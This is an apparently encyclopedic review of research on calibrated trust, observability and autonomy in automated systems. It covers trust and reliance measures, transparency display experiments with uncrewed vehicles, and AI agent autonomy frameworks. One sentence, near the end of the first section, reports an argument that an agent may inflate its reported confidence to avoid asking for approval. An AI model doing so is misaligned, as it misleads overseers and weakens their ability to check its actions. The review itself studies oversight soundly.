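# Observability, calibrated trust and autonomy in automated systems

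## What the terms mean and the two claims at issue

Automated systems fly airliners, steer ships, control factory processes and, more recently, write software. In most of these settings a person is still responsible for the outcome and has to judge how far to depend on a machine they only partly understand. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with technology, have written about this problem since the 1970s. Designers often respond to it with two claims. The first is that if people can see what a system is doing, they will trust it about the right amount. The second is that once they do, it is safe to let the system do more on its own. Either claim could be true while the other is false. Seeing why requires some care with words such as "trust" and "autonomy", which people use loosely in everyday speech.

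### Trust and reliance

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review on which much later work builds, begins with examples of people trusting automation too much or too little. The pilots of an Airbus A320 trusted the autopilot and did not take over even as it crashed the aircraft. When the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. By contrast, operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers and lost much of the benefit.

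Lee and See define trust as a person's attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help them reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they stand to lose something. Reliance is what the person then does, such as accepting advice or leaving the autopilot engaged. Lee and See link the two with a chain borrowed from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances permit. Often they don't permit it, as when an operator trusts a controller fully but has no time to switch it on, or finds that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. People also rely on systems for reasons that have little to do with trust. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, mention saving time and reducing workload. A log showing that someone accepted 95 of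 100 suggestions therefore records their reliance but not what they thought of the system.

A widely used definition from organisational research instead treats trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, which makes it closer to an intention. Lee and See define trust as an attitude because, if it meant the decision to rely, nobody could separate its effect from that of a heavy workload or of the operator's confidence in their own skill.

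Lee and See take their terms for the two ways reliance goes wrong, misuse and disuse, from Parasuraman and Riley (1997), who sorted people's dealings with automation into use, misuse, disuse and abuse. Use means that an operator voluntarily switches automation on or off. Misuse is overreliance, which leads to poor monitoring and biased decisions. Disuse is neglect or underuse, which they say is commonly caused by false alarms. Abuse occurs when designers and managers automate a function without proper regard for the people working alongside it, so that the operator is left with whatever tasks the machine doesn't do. Abuse can encourage both misuse and disuse.

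Studies of AI advice usually apply a narrower test, one output at a time. Overreliance then means accepting a wrong output, and underreliance means rejecting a right one. (Ibrahim and colleagues also count it as overreliance when a person hands over a task they should have kept.) This test is convenient for experiments, but it can count the results of a sensible policy as overreliance. If a system is right 99 times in 100 and its user has no easy way to check it, accepting everything is probably the user's best policy, yet one acceptance in every hundred is overreliance. Rejecting a wrong output doesn't guarantee a good result either. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014), a US Army Research Laboratory report, has a separate category for operators who override a faulty suggestion but replace it with another mistake.

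Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Lee and See draw this as a diagonal line on a graph of trust against capability. Points above the line represent overtrust, which may lead to misuse, and points below it represent distrust, which may lead to disuse. A real person's position on the graph has to be measured, which is difficult.

### What a system discloses and what a person can use

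Transparency concerns disclosure. *AI RMF 1.0* (2023), the voluntary risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), ties transparency to how much information about an AI system and its outputs is available to the people who interact with it, whether or not they know they are doing so. On this reading, a manual adds to transparency even if nobody opens it.

In *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, a report to NASA on airline cockpits, Woods and Sarter (1998) use "observability" to refer to the mental work needed to extract meaning from the available data. They distinguish it from data availability, which means only that the data are present somewhere. Their example of very low observability is the mode indications on the pilot's primary display, which show what the automatic flight system is currently set to do. Although these are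 right in front of the crew, one pilot told them that changes can always sneak in "unless you stare at it". Their example of high observability is the moving map, which lets a crew see at a glance where the aircraft is and where it is heading. They propose testing any display by whether it helps people notice more than they were looking for.

In *Data Availability Isn't Observability*, written for a company that sells software-monitoring tools, the engineer Fred Hebert (2024) illustrates the difference with a painting cut into a jigsaw puzzle, with every piece lying face up. The pieces contain all of the painting's data. A simple outline contains far less, but a person who has never seen the painting will learn more from the outline, and sooner. Someone who already knows the painting may do well with the pieces. Observability thus depends on the observer as well as on the display, and a screen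 that serves an experienced engineer may be close to useless for a new one.

The literature does not always separate the two terms this clearly. Chen and colleagues, for instance, define transparency by how well an interface lets an operator comprehend an agent's intent, performance, plans and reasoning, which covers much of what Woods and Sarter mean by observability. The distinction is still useful because a designer can increase transparency without increasing observability. Woods and Sarter warn that adding a new indicator or alarm for each problem as it comes up gives the crew more data and makes it harder for them to pick out what matters.

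### Two senses of autonomy

"Autonomy" also has two meanings, which Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013) draw from ordinary usage in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*. One is self-sufficiency, the ability to take care of oneself, as when a person can live independently. The other is self-directedness, or freedom from outside control, as in an autonomous region of a country. A machine's self-sufficiency is what it can do alone, and its self-directedness is what people let it do alone.

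Their example of the gap is NASA's early Mars rovers. The rovers had advanced capabilities for acting on their own, but a failure would have been very costly and NASA did not fully trust those capabilities. It therefore had a sizeable team of engineers manage the rovers in detail, which limited how much they did on their own without changing what they were able to do.

Bradshaw and colleagues plot the two senses against each other and name the trouble that designers meet in each corner of the diagram:

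| | Low self-sufficiency | High self-sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| **High self-directedness** | Over-trust: people let the machine act freely in situations beyond its ability | Not well understood: the machine is able and free to act, but people cannot follow what it is doing |
| **Low self-directedness** | Burden: the machine can do little alone, so the work falls to people | Under-reliance: the machine could act alone, but people or rules prevent it |

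The rovers belong at the bottom right. In this scheme, the designer's task is to move from burden towards the top right by raising ability and freedom together. But even a machine that is both capable and free is of limited use to colleagues who cannot tell what it is about to do.

The diagram's labels mix attitude with behaviour. "Over-trust" here describes how much freedom people grant a machine, which in Lee and See's terms is a form of reliance. A manager who leaves a weak system unattended because the night shift is short of staff may not trust it at all. The diagram also has no axis for how serious a failure would be, although Bradshaw and colleagues observe that people restrict machines when errors could be disastrous. Nobody can right a rover that overturns on Mars, so a vehicle that would complete 98 drives out of 100 might be highly capable by ordinary standards and still not be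 worth leaving unattended. Bradshaw and colleagues class the rovers as a case of under-reliance, but whether NASA was too timid or sensibly careful depends on the odds and consequences of failure, which the diagram leaves out.

Self-sufficiency also depends on the task and the setting. A household thermostat, another of their examples, looks autonomous in a home but would not if it were installed as an outdoor sensor in Antarctica.

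Writers on AI agents, which are programs that use AI models to carry out multi-step tasks, have recently made the same distinction. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) treats autonomy as a design decision and shows how a developer can vary the user's role without changing the underlying model. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) rates an agent twice, once for the autonomy it is technically capable of and once for the autonomy its operators allow. The second rating depends partly on the first. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), however, most evaluations of agent autonomy still rely on capability benchmarks, which measure how well an agent performs but provide little information about how much it involves its user.

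### The two claims

The first claim is psychological: observability brings trust into line with capability, whether that means raising trust or lowering it. Chen and colleagues do not expect trust to rise with transparency, because an operator who understands from an interface that a system is unreliable should trust it less. NIST's framework instead states that transparency, by promoting understanding, "increases confidence in the AI system", but more confidence is a good result only where the system deserves it.

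The second claim is that observability supports giving a system more autonomy, in the sense of self-directedness. That decision depends on what the system can do, how much harm a mistake would cause, and whether someone could stop it in time, as well as on people's state of mind. The claim is easy to confuse with its converse. Woods and Sarter argue that machines with more autonomy need to be more observable, but observability can be necessary for safe autonomy and still be far from enough to justify it.

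The two claims are easy to conflate. *Toward Safe and Responsible AI Agents* (2026) moves from one to the other within a few paragraphs, saying that agents earn trust through observable, reliable performance, that the aim is calibrated trust, and that autonomy may then grow with explicit human approval. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do scientific work, links the claims more closely. It argues that when a human reviewer checks a finding, the strength of that check depends entirely on how well the reviewer's trust matches the agent's reliability, and that a record of approvals alone cannot distinguish careful review from rubber-stamping. The second claim would depend heavily on the first if human reviewers were the only safeguard, but they seldom have to be.

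Observability can calibrate trust without giving grounds for more autonomy. Woods and Sarter describe users who can follow a machine's reasoning and say what is wrong with its solution, but who can't influence it except by taking over the whole job by hand. These users may know exactly how far to trust the machine, but they still have no grounds to leave it alone for longer, because when it goes wrong they must take over a worsening situation partway through, without the tools they had just been using. They lack directability, the ease with which a person can redirect or stop a system while it works.

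For the reverse case, imagine a warehouse robot that records each movement it plans before making it. Engineers study these plans until they understand them well enough to write a rule that blocks any movement likely to cause a collision. The warehouse staff never look at the plans. Some of them think the robot is infallible and others want it scrapped, and the rule changes neither opinion. The company still has a better case for letting the robot run unattended, because the rule blocks these movements whatever the staff believe. Bradshaw and colleagues mention automated policies of this kind as a way to restrict a machine, but the restriction also lets people give the robot more freedom in everything else. Arguably, this shifts the problem of calibration to the engineers, who now have to trust their rule. But they can test a fixed rule against thousands of recorded movements, which is usually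 easier than correcting the attitudes of an entire shift.

Opinion on the two claims falls into several camps. Christoffersen and Woods, in *How to make automated systems team players* (2002), hold that people and machines can cooperate well if designers build in observability and directability from the beginning. Chen and colleagues look to transparent interfaces to calibrate trust. With a focus on governance, *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026) proposes relaxing oversight gradually as an agent's behaviour passes validation, while keeping monitoring and audit in place. Others are more sceptical. Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) questions automating the routine work and leaving a human operator to deal with whatever is abnormal. More recent sceptics doubt the information that systems give people. Ibrahim and colleagues list explanations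 among the factors that influence overreliance, and *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) argues that an agent whose freedom depends on the confidence it reports may inflate that confidence to avoid having to ask for approval.

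## How to measure whether trust is calibrated

To test whether observability calibrates trust, researchers need to distinguish trust that fits a system from trust that is merely high or low. Besides calibration, Lee and See describe resolution and specificity as properties that make trust appropriate. Resolution is how finely a person's trust reflects differences in capability. When resolution is poor, a large change in what the system can do produces only a small change in trust.

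Specificity is how closely trust attaches to a particular part of the system or a particular time. A pilot with high functional specificity trusts each autopilot mode according to what that mode can do, while a pilot with low functional specificity has one level of trust in the whole autopilot. Temporal specificity is high if trust follows the system's capability from moment to moment, for instance by falling when fog blocks a sensor, and low if trust reflects only its long-run average.

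Good calibration on average can hide poor resolution. Suppose a ship's camera system correctly identifies 95% of nearby vessels by day but only 35% at night, and makes three quarters of its identifications by day. Its overall accuracy is 80%. A watch officer who always expects it to be right 80% of the time is calibrated on average, but trusts it slightly too little by day and far too much at night.

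### Why a questionnaire is not enough

The most direct way to measure trust is to ask people to rate statements such as "I think I can trust the AI" on a scale from 1 to 7. An average of 5.5 gives some indication of their attitude, but calibration depends on how that attitude compares with what the system can do, so 5.5 might be too high for one system and too low for another. Measuring the system's accuracy doesn't solve this, because nobody has established what accuracy would justify a 5.5. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2024) names this as the main disadvantage of questionnaires. Of the 65 papers it reviewed, nearly 40% relied on self-reports, about 26% on behaviour and nearly 20% on both; the rest had no user study.

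Researchers usually test calibration by varying the system's reliability. Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023), in *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, surveyed 96 studies and found that most compared trust in a highly reliable system with trust in a less reliable one. If people trusted the more reliable system more, the researchers took this as calibration. But this comparison only tests whether people rank the systems correctly. They might rate their trust at 6.5 for a system that is right 90% of the time and 6 for one that is right 60% of the time, and still trust both far too much. Correlating trust with reliability has the same limitation, because adding a point to everyone's rating would not change the correlation.

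Goroza, McCarthy-Bui and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Calibration*, propose measuring trust, reliance and capability on comparable numerical scales. They designed an online game in which a player and a robot sort shapes from a conveyor belt. The robot can sort 20%, 50% or 80% of the shapes in time. Players decide how much of the work to hand over and report their trust every 20 pieces. The study is still a plan and has no results yet. Even with such scales, the best share to hand over may not equal the robot's capability, because it also depends on how well the player copes with the rest. If researchers ask players what percentage of shapes the robot will sort, the answer is, in Lee and See's terms, a belief about reliability, which is one of the things trust is based on.

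Trust ratings also predict behaviour imperfectly. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who gave an AI system higher trust ratings followed its advice more often, but the correlation was only 0.425, so the ratings accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often people followed the advice. Lee and See cite a more surprising result from Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman, who measured complacency about automation with a questionnaire. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, people who scored as more complacent detected 53.4% of its failures, while the others detected only 18.7%.

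### Telling right advice from wrong

If an aid gives separate pieces of advice, and the researcher knows which of them are right, behaviour can be sorted into four outcomes:

| | Person accepts | Person rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
| **Advice is wrong** | Overreliance | Appropriate rejection |

Signal detection theory, a standard way to analyse how well people pick out a signal from noise, turns these counts into two measures. It assumes that each piece of advice makes some impression of soundness on the user, who accepts it if the impression is strong enough. Right advice tends to make a better impression than wrong advice, but the two overlap. The user's results therefore depend on how far apart the two kinds of advice seem, and on how strong an impression the user requires before accepting. Let H be the share of right advice that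 the user accepts, and F the share of wrong advice. Then:

d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.75) is about 0.67 and z(0.40) is about −0.25. The first measure, d', shows how well the user tells right advice from wrong, and is zero for someone who accepts both equally often. The second, c, shows the user's general leaning, and is negative for someone who tends to accept advice and positive for someone who tends to reject it. Of the two, d' is closer to Lee and See's resolution, although it describes what people do with advice rather than their attitude to its source.

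Imagine an aid that advises on 100 cases and is right in 80 of them. The table shows how one user might respond with no display, with display A and with display B. It also shows two users who each follow a fixed policy. A response is correct if the user accepts right advice or rejects wrong advice.

| | Right advice accepted (of 80) | Wrong advice accepted (of 20) | d' | c | Correct responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
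| No display | 60 | 8 | 0.93 | −0.21 | 72 |
| Display A | 72 | 14 | 0.76 | −0.90 | 78 |
| Display B | 72 | 4 | 2.12 | −0.22 | 88 |
| Accepts 80% at random | 64 | 16 | 0 | −0.84 | 68 |
| Accepts everything | 80 | 20 | not defined | not defined | 80 |

With no display, H is 60/80, or 0.75, and F is 8/20, or 0.40, so d' is 0.674 + 0.253, or about 0.93. Both displays raise the number of correct responses. Display B does so by helping the user to recognise wrong advice. Display A makes the user readier to accept any advice, which raises the total because most of the advice is right, even though the user tells right from wrong slightly less well. A designer who looked only at the total would wrongly conclude that A had improved the user's judgement. The user would have given more correct responses by ignoring display A and accepting all the advice.

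The user who accepts a random 80% of the aid's advice matches the aid's average reliability. A researcher who compared acceptance rates with accuracy would call this user perfectly calibrated, but the user accepts correct and incorrect advice at the same rate and has the worst score in the table.

Whether display A is worth having depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does and how accurate the aid is. With display A, the user rejects 12 fewer right answers than with no display but accepts 6 more wrong ones. If accepting a wrong answer does more than twice as much harm as rejecting a right one, the user is better off without the display. If only half the aid's advice were right, and the user accepted the same shares of right and wrong advice as before, display A would lower the number of correct responses from about 68 to 60.

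*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people check AI-assisted work, defines overreliance as a threshold for accepting that work that is too lenient for the stakes, and reflexive suspicion as one that is too strict. A test that counts only the errors people catch will reward those who doubt everything, so the paper recommends including true but surprising statements alongside the errors.

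Real experiments have also produced results like display A's. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to AI advice raised the overall score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but there was no sign that people had become better at telling right advice from wrong.

### What the person would have decided alone

The four-way table has a weakness of its own. A doctor who accepts a correct diagnosis from an aid may have recognised good advice, or may have reached the same diagnosis already. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore have people decide once before they see the advice and again afterwards. They leave out cases where the first decision and the advice agree, because nobody can tell whether the person then relied on the AI or on themselves. For the rest they calculate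 two shares:

- **Relative AI reliance:** among cases where the person was wrong at first and the advice was right, the share in which the person switched to the advice.
- **Relative self-reliance:** among cases where the person was right at first and the advice was wrong, the share in which the person kept their own answer.

Both shares would ideally be 100%, but Schemmer and colleagues don't expect anyone to achieve this, partly because some AI errors follow no pattern that a person could learn to spot.

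Schemmer and colleagues tried the measures on 200 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The AI was normally right 86% of the time, but the researchers chose the reviews so that half its advice was wrong. Among participants who saw the advice without explanations, relative AI reliance was 30% and relative self-reliance was 72%. This means that when participants disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer 30% of the time if it was right and 28% of the time if it was wrong, which gives a d' of only about 0.04. These rates suggest that participants mostly could not recognise wrong advice, although Schemmer and colleagues took the 72% as a sign that they could. Self-reliance means little on its own, because someone who ignored all advice would score 100%. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) shows why it helps to report both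 measures, since explanations that included examples raised AI reliance but lowered self-reliance.

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, applied the signal detection formulas to disagreements in 10 datasets, with over 41,000 decisions on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. People adopted the AI's answer in 34% of the disagreements where it was right, and rejected it in 80% of those where it was wrong. Put into the formulas, these averages give a d' of about 0.43 and a c of about 0.63, so people discriminated poorly and also leaned towards rejecting advice. The AI was right in roughly 62% of the disagreements. By a rough calculation, people ended up with the right answer in about 52% of them, so they would have done better to give way every time. (For four of the datasets, Berger and colleagues had to estimate first answers from a separate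 group who worked without AI.)

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, start from a contradiction in earlier experiments. People working with an AI often did better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they relied on it too little. Yet most of their losses came from accepting wrong advice, which counts as overreliance. Guo and colleagues resolve this by separating how often a person follows the AI from which occasions the person chooses. They define reliance as the probability of following the AI when it disagrees with the person's own answer, and compare the person's score with two benchmarks:

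- The best score that an ideal decision-maker could achieve with the same information.
- The best score that this decision-maker could achieve while following the AI exactly as often as the person does.

The gap between the two benchmarks is the reliance loss, meaning the points lost by following the AI too often or too rarely. Following it on the wrong occasions lowers the person's actual score further below the lower benchmark, and this second gap is the discrimination loss.

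The idea applies loosely to the invented aid if we ignore first answers and suppose that an ideal user could spot every error. The user with display A accepts 86 pieces of advice. An ideal user who had to accept 86 would take all 80 right ones and 6 wrong ones, and so make 6 mistakes. The user with display A makes 22, so the other 16 come from poor discrimination. The user who accepts 80% at random accepts exactly the right number, so all 32 of this user's mistakes come from poor discrimination.

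Guo and colleagues reanalysed three published experiments. In one, by Bansal and colleagues, people answered questions from a law school admission test with AI advice. They followed the AI more often than was ideal, but this lowered their scores much less than following it on the wrong questions did. Lowering their general trust in the AI would therefore have made little difference, because they mainly needed help seeing when it was likely to fail. Guo and colleagues' main estimate of the ideal score is close to what people could achieve with hindsight, so people may fall short of it partly because they missed errors that nobody could have spotted. However, a more conservative estimate led to the same conclusions.

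Researchers have not agreed on a single measure. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found that 10 used the four-way approach, 10 used that of Schemmer and colleagues, and 2 measured whether the AI's influence had helped or harmed the final decision. These approaches label the same behavior differently. If someone starts with a wrong answer, receives wrong advice and stays wrong, this is overreliance in the four-way table, but Schemmer and colleagues leave it out. If someone is wrong at first and switches to right advice, the third approach's term is "beneficial over-reliance". Overreliance rates reported in two papers may therefore measure different events. The most common measure, used in 16 of the experiments, was the accuracy of final decisions, which cannot distinguish display A's kind of improvement from display B's.

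Most of this evidence also comes from people with little at stake. Of the 22 experiments, 20 used laypeople or crowd workers, and Wischnewski and colleagues found no field studies among the 96 they reviewed. In a real workplace, people may learn whether advice was right only months later, or never.

The measures are harder to apply when people delegate a whole task, because someone riding in an automated car does not accept or reject its decisions one by one. Researchers can still compare how much people delegate with how much they ideally should. Wischnewski and colleagues describe an experiment by Jensen and colleagues in which participants searched images for dangerous vehicles and could pass some of the images to an automated aid. Participants earned credit for speed and accuracy, so the researchers could calculate the ideal number of images to hand over at a given level of reliability.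 They classed handing over 18 images as overtrust and only 10 as undertrust. Strictly speaking, both labels describe reliance, which can be high for reasons other than trust.

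## Displays that show operators a machine's state, reasons and confidence

Many experiments on what operators should see are based on the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model by Chen and colleagues. An agent here is any machine or program that senses its surroundings and acts on them to reach a goal, such as a robot or a route planner. The model divides what an agent can disclose into three levels. Researchers usually test it by comparing screens that show more or fewer levels.

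### The three levels on one screen

The levels follow Mica Endsley's theory of situation awareness, in which a person perceives the things around them, works out what they mean together, and projects what will happen next. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for Australia's defence science agency, repeats Endsley's example of a military pilot who sees three enemy aircraft, infers their purpose from their positions, and estimates how likely they are to attack. The SAT model describes what an operator needs to know to understand a machine in the same three ways.

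In *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member* (2015), Boyce, Chen and colleagues built screens that show what each level adds. They simulated a small uncrewed ground vehicle that travels with soldiers on foot.

- **Level 1, state and goals:** what the agent is doing, what it is trying to achieve and what it proposes to do. On the screen, the vehicle moves along a planned path on a map. Four symbols show the condition of its perception, battery, mechanical parts and communications, each in green, yellow or red.
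- **Level 2, reasoning:** why the agent acts as it does, including the constraints it has taken into account. The map now also has coloured regions for shelling, communications and terrain. A red communications region, for instance, contains jamming devices. If the communications symbol turns yellow there, the operator can see why.
- **Level 3, projected outcomes:** what the agent expects to happen, how likely it is to succeed and how uncertain it is. A second set of symbols shows the condition in which the vehicle expects to finish the route. The opacity of each region shows whether the information about it is certain.

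Chen and colleagues did not think an operator always needs all three levels. An operator with little time might need only the proposed action and its likely outcome, although Bhaskara noted that nobody had tested this. Chen and colleagues also expected fuller displays to increase workload, because operators would have more to read, unless the machine took over some of the operators' calculations.

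Level 3 combines forecasts with warnings that they may be wrong, and the two can affect people differently. An operator who sees a forecast that the battery will last has a reason to let the vehicle continue, but also has a reason to check if the display warns that the forecast may be wrong.

### Effects on trust

Boyce and colleagues tested 45 college students, though they presented their results as evidence that such displays could improve soldiers' trust. Each student saw one version of the screen, with 15 students per version. They watched the vehicle through six scenarios and answered questions about it. They rated their trust on 11 items before and after the scenarios, for a total score between 11 and 77.

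Average trust rose from 57.2 to 60.7 among students who saw the status symbols and the regions. It fell slightly in the other two groups, from 54.6 to 52.7 with the symbols alone and from 61.5 to 60.1 with the full display. The changes differed across the three groups by a statistically significant amount (p = 0.045), but no two groups differed reliably, and a second trust questionnaire showed no such pattern. The students with the full display also began with the highest trust, so their final score is weak evidence of the display's effect.

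Students learned more from the fuller screens. When asked why the vehicle's resources had fallen, those who saw the regions scored 86%. Those who saw only the symbols scored 31%, but their screen did not contain the answer. On questions that students could answer from every version of the screen, no two groups differed reliably. The vehicle never gave advice that a student could accept or reject, so the experiment can't show whether any change in trust was justified.

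Later studies disagree about what raises trust. *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2017) reports that trust rose with transparency, but that adding uncertainty to the display did not raise it further. Bhaskara describes an experiment in which people trusted the agent's recommendations reliably more than with a basic display only when they saw uncertainty as well as reasons. Higher trust is not necessarily better calibrated, so it is more useful to know whether people with the fuller display reject the machine's mistakes.

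### Catching mistakes by comparing reasons with other information

In two experiments with uncrewed vehicles, participants received advice that was often wrong. In the first, *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016), participants sent a mixed team of vehicles on missions. For each mission, an agent recommended one plan and offered an alternative. The recommended plan was wrong in three out of eight missions because of outside information, such as the commander's intent or new intelligence.

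Every participant completed eight missions with each of three displays. The first showed only the plans. The second added the agent's reasons, in a text box and as a wheel whose wedges represented factors such as speed and coverage. The third also showed uncertainty by making a wedge partly transparent and adding a statement such as "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed".

In the other experiment, reported in *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017), 60 people supervised a convoy of three vehicles in a simulated city while watching camera feeds for threats and answering questions from their commander. Over three missions, an agent suggested 18 route changes to avoid hazards such as dense fog. Participants should have rejected six of these, using information in the commander's messages, such as a report that a hazard had cleared.

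Twenty people saw only the recommendation to change route, twenty also saw the reason for it, and the remaining twenty saw the reason and how many hours earlier the agent had received the report behind it. The table gives average results from both experiments. The values of d', which measures how well people tell right advice from wrong, are rough calculations from these averages.

| Experiment | Display | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | d' |
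|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercado and colleagues | Plans only | 76% | 55% | 0.83 |
| | Plans and reasons | 87% | 67% | 1.57 |
| | Plans, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 2.10 |
| Wright and colleagues | Recommendation only | 93% | 46% | 1.36 |
| | Recommendation and reason | 91% | 81% | 2.21 |
| | Recommendation, reason and age of report | 94% | 56% | 1.68 |

Reasons helped in both experiments, and they did more than make people more willing to agree. In the convoy task, people who saw a reason accepted an average of 1.14 of the six wrong suggestions, compared with 3.25 for people who saw none. Of the eight people who accepted all six, six had seen no reason. A reason could help by showing the operator which fact to question. For example, the agent might recommend a detour because of fog when the commander has just reported that the fog is gone. Without the stated reason, the operator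 would have to connect the report to the detour unaided.

The fullest displays had opposite effects. A statement of uncertainty made Mercado and colleagues' participants more likely to reject wrong advice. In the convoy task, adding the age of the report raised the average number of wrong suggestions accepted from 1.14 to 2.65. One plausible explanation is that operators can learn what to doubt from "it is uncertain how fog will affect speed", whereas knowing that a report is four hours old helps less unless they also know how quickly fog clears.

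Wright and colleagues attribute the return of errors to complacency brought on by ambiguous information, but the evidence for that cause is weaker than the evidence that errors returned. They treated quick decisions as a possible sign of complacency, yet people took longer over their wrong acceptances when they saw the report's age (7.9 seconds on average) than when they saw the reason alone (6.1 seconds). The researchers had also told participants that the suggested route was at least as safe as the original, so someone confused by an old report might have accepted the detour as a precaution.

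People who saw the report's age also scored highest on questions about what was around the convoy, but they used the agent's advice less well than people who saw only the reason for it. Better situation awareness therefore does not guarantee better reliance.

The trust ratings support the same conclusion. On a scale from 12 to 84, people who saw the reason alone averaged 54.4, compared with 58.6 for those who saw no reason and 61.6 for those who also saw the report's age. Only the difference between 54.4 and 61.6 was statistically reliable. Wright and colleagues had predicted that the reason would increase trust. But the agent was wrong a third of the time, so the lower rating may have been more appropriate, although the questionnaire can't establish that.

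In a second experiment, Wright and colleagues also showed people the possible hazards on the suggested route. With this extra information, seeing the agent's reason had little effect on how often they accepted wrong advice. The benefit of a reason seems to depend partly on what else the operator can see.

### When the machine's calculation is wrong

In the 2024 study *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, 131 students each completed 200 missions, choosing between two uncrewed vehicles according to travel time, fuel consumption and how easily others could detect them. They also had to allow for conditions such as rain. A decision aid recommended the right vehicle 75% of the time. When it was wrong, it had left out a relevant condition, miscalculated a condition's effect, or both.

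For half the missions, the students saw bar charts of how the aid had scored each vehicle. Symbols above each bar showed the conditions the aid had included, with a number for each condition's effect. If the aid had overlooked the rain, the rain symbol appeared on the map but not on the chart. Students had up to 25 seconds to decide, and could find the mistake by comparing the two.

Operators using the more detailed display accepted right advice more often, decided faster, and reported a lower workload and higher trust than with a simpler display, but they rejected wrong advice no more often. Their d', which measures how well they distinguished right advice from wrong, therefore rose by about a third of a standard deviation. They also became more inclined to agree with the aid overall. A display like this is useful where the main problem is that people reject good advice, but less useful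 where accepting wrong advice is dangerous.

The source of the mistakes may explain much of the difference from the earlier experiments. With the convoy, a person could compare a stated reason with a message from the commander, while the students had to check several scores against a map and perhaps repeat some of the arithmetic. Showing the evidence on the screen did not make the students look for mistakes, or at least not carefully enough to find them.

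*The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (2023) gives some support to this explanation. In the study, people checked the automation less when it was more transparent, but their decisions were no more accurate. The researchers counted the reduced checking as a benefit because it saved time. That is reasonable if the checks were unnecessary, but a supervisor whose job is to catch rare mistakes may need them. When the missions carried more risk, people checked more and were better at rejecting wrong advice.

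### Why the reviews disagree

Reviews differ in how strongly they support the conclusion that transparency works. The most favourable view is that it helps people use automation more accurately without slowing them down or adding to their workload. The 2024 study attributes this view to several reviews, including *Meta-analysis Qualifying and Quantifying the Benefits of Automation Transparency* (Sargent, Walters and Wickens, 2023). Van de Merwe reviewed 17 articles in *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, a thesis on ships that can steer themselves. The results were generally favourable for people who respond to a machine's proposals or supervise it, but varied between tasks and types of agent.

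Bhaskara was more cautious about the five studies available in 2017. Showing operators the machine's reasons seemed to improve performance without changing workload, but the fullest display was not always the best, and the findings on trust conflicted. Rajabiyazdi was more cautious still in *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, which combined measures of task performance from ten studies and did not establish that transparency improves performance on average in comparable studies.

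Transparency may still have an effect despite that result. A meta-analysis estimates an average across studies, which may be uncertain if the studies are few or their results differ widely. If one display helps people reject bad advice and another only gives them more to read, the average may be a poor guide to either. A review that reports a favourable trend can therefore be consistent with a meta-analysis that finds no dependable average effect.

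Part of the disagreement comes from grouping different displays under one name. "High transparency" meant showing uncertainty in Mercado and colleagues' experiment and showing the age of a report in the convoy task. In other studies it meant showing predicted outcomes, and even these had mixed effects. Bhaskara describes an experiment by Selkowitz and colleagues with the same kind of ground vehicle that Boyce and colleagues simulated. People understood the vehicle's reasoning and future state best when they saw predicted outcomes, but adding uncertainty brought no further gain. In a separate experiment, people who had to conserve fuel while planning a route for soldiers and a robot used more of it when they saw both predictions and reasons than when they saw only reasons.

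The benefit of transparency can also depend on how reliable people expect the aid to be. The 2024 study cites an experiment in which Gegoff and colleagues told people before each set of missions how reliable the aid would be. Greater transparency helped people reject wrong advice when they expected an unreliable aid, but not when they expected a reliable one. Gegoff and colleagues suspected that people had not examined the display closely when they expected the aid to be right. A study that uses a highly reliable aid might therefore find that transparency does little to help people catch mistakes, even if a similar display would help them with a worse aid.

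Time pressure can also limit the benefit. In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, people had either 25 or 12 seconds to accept or reject advice about an uncrewed vehicle. Transparency improved their accuracy but did not make up for the accuracy they lost when they had only 12 seconds.

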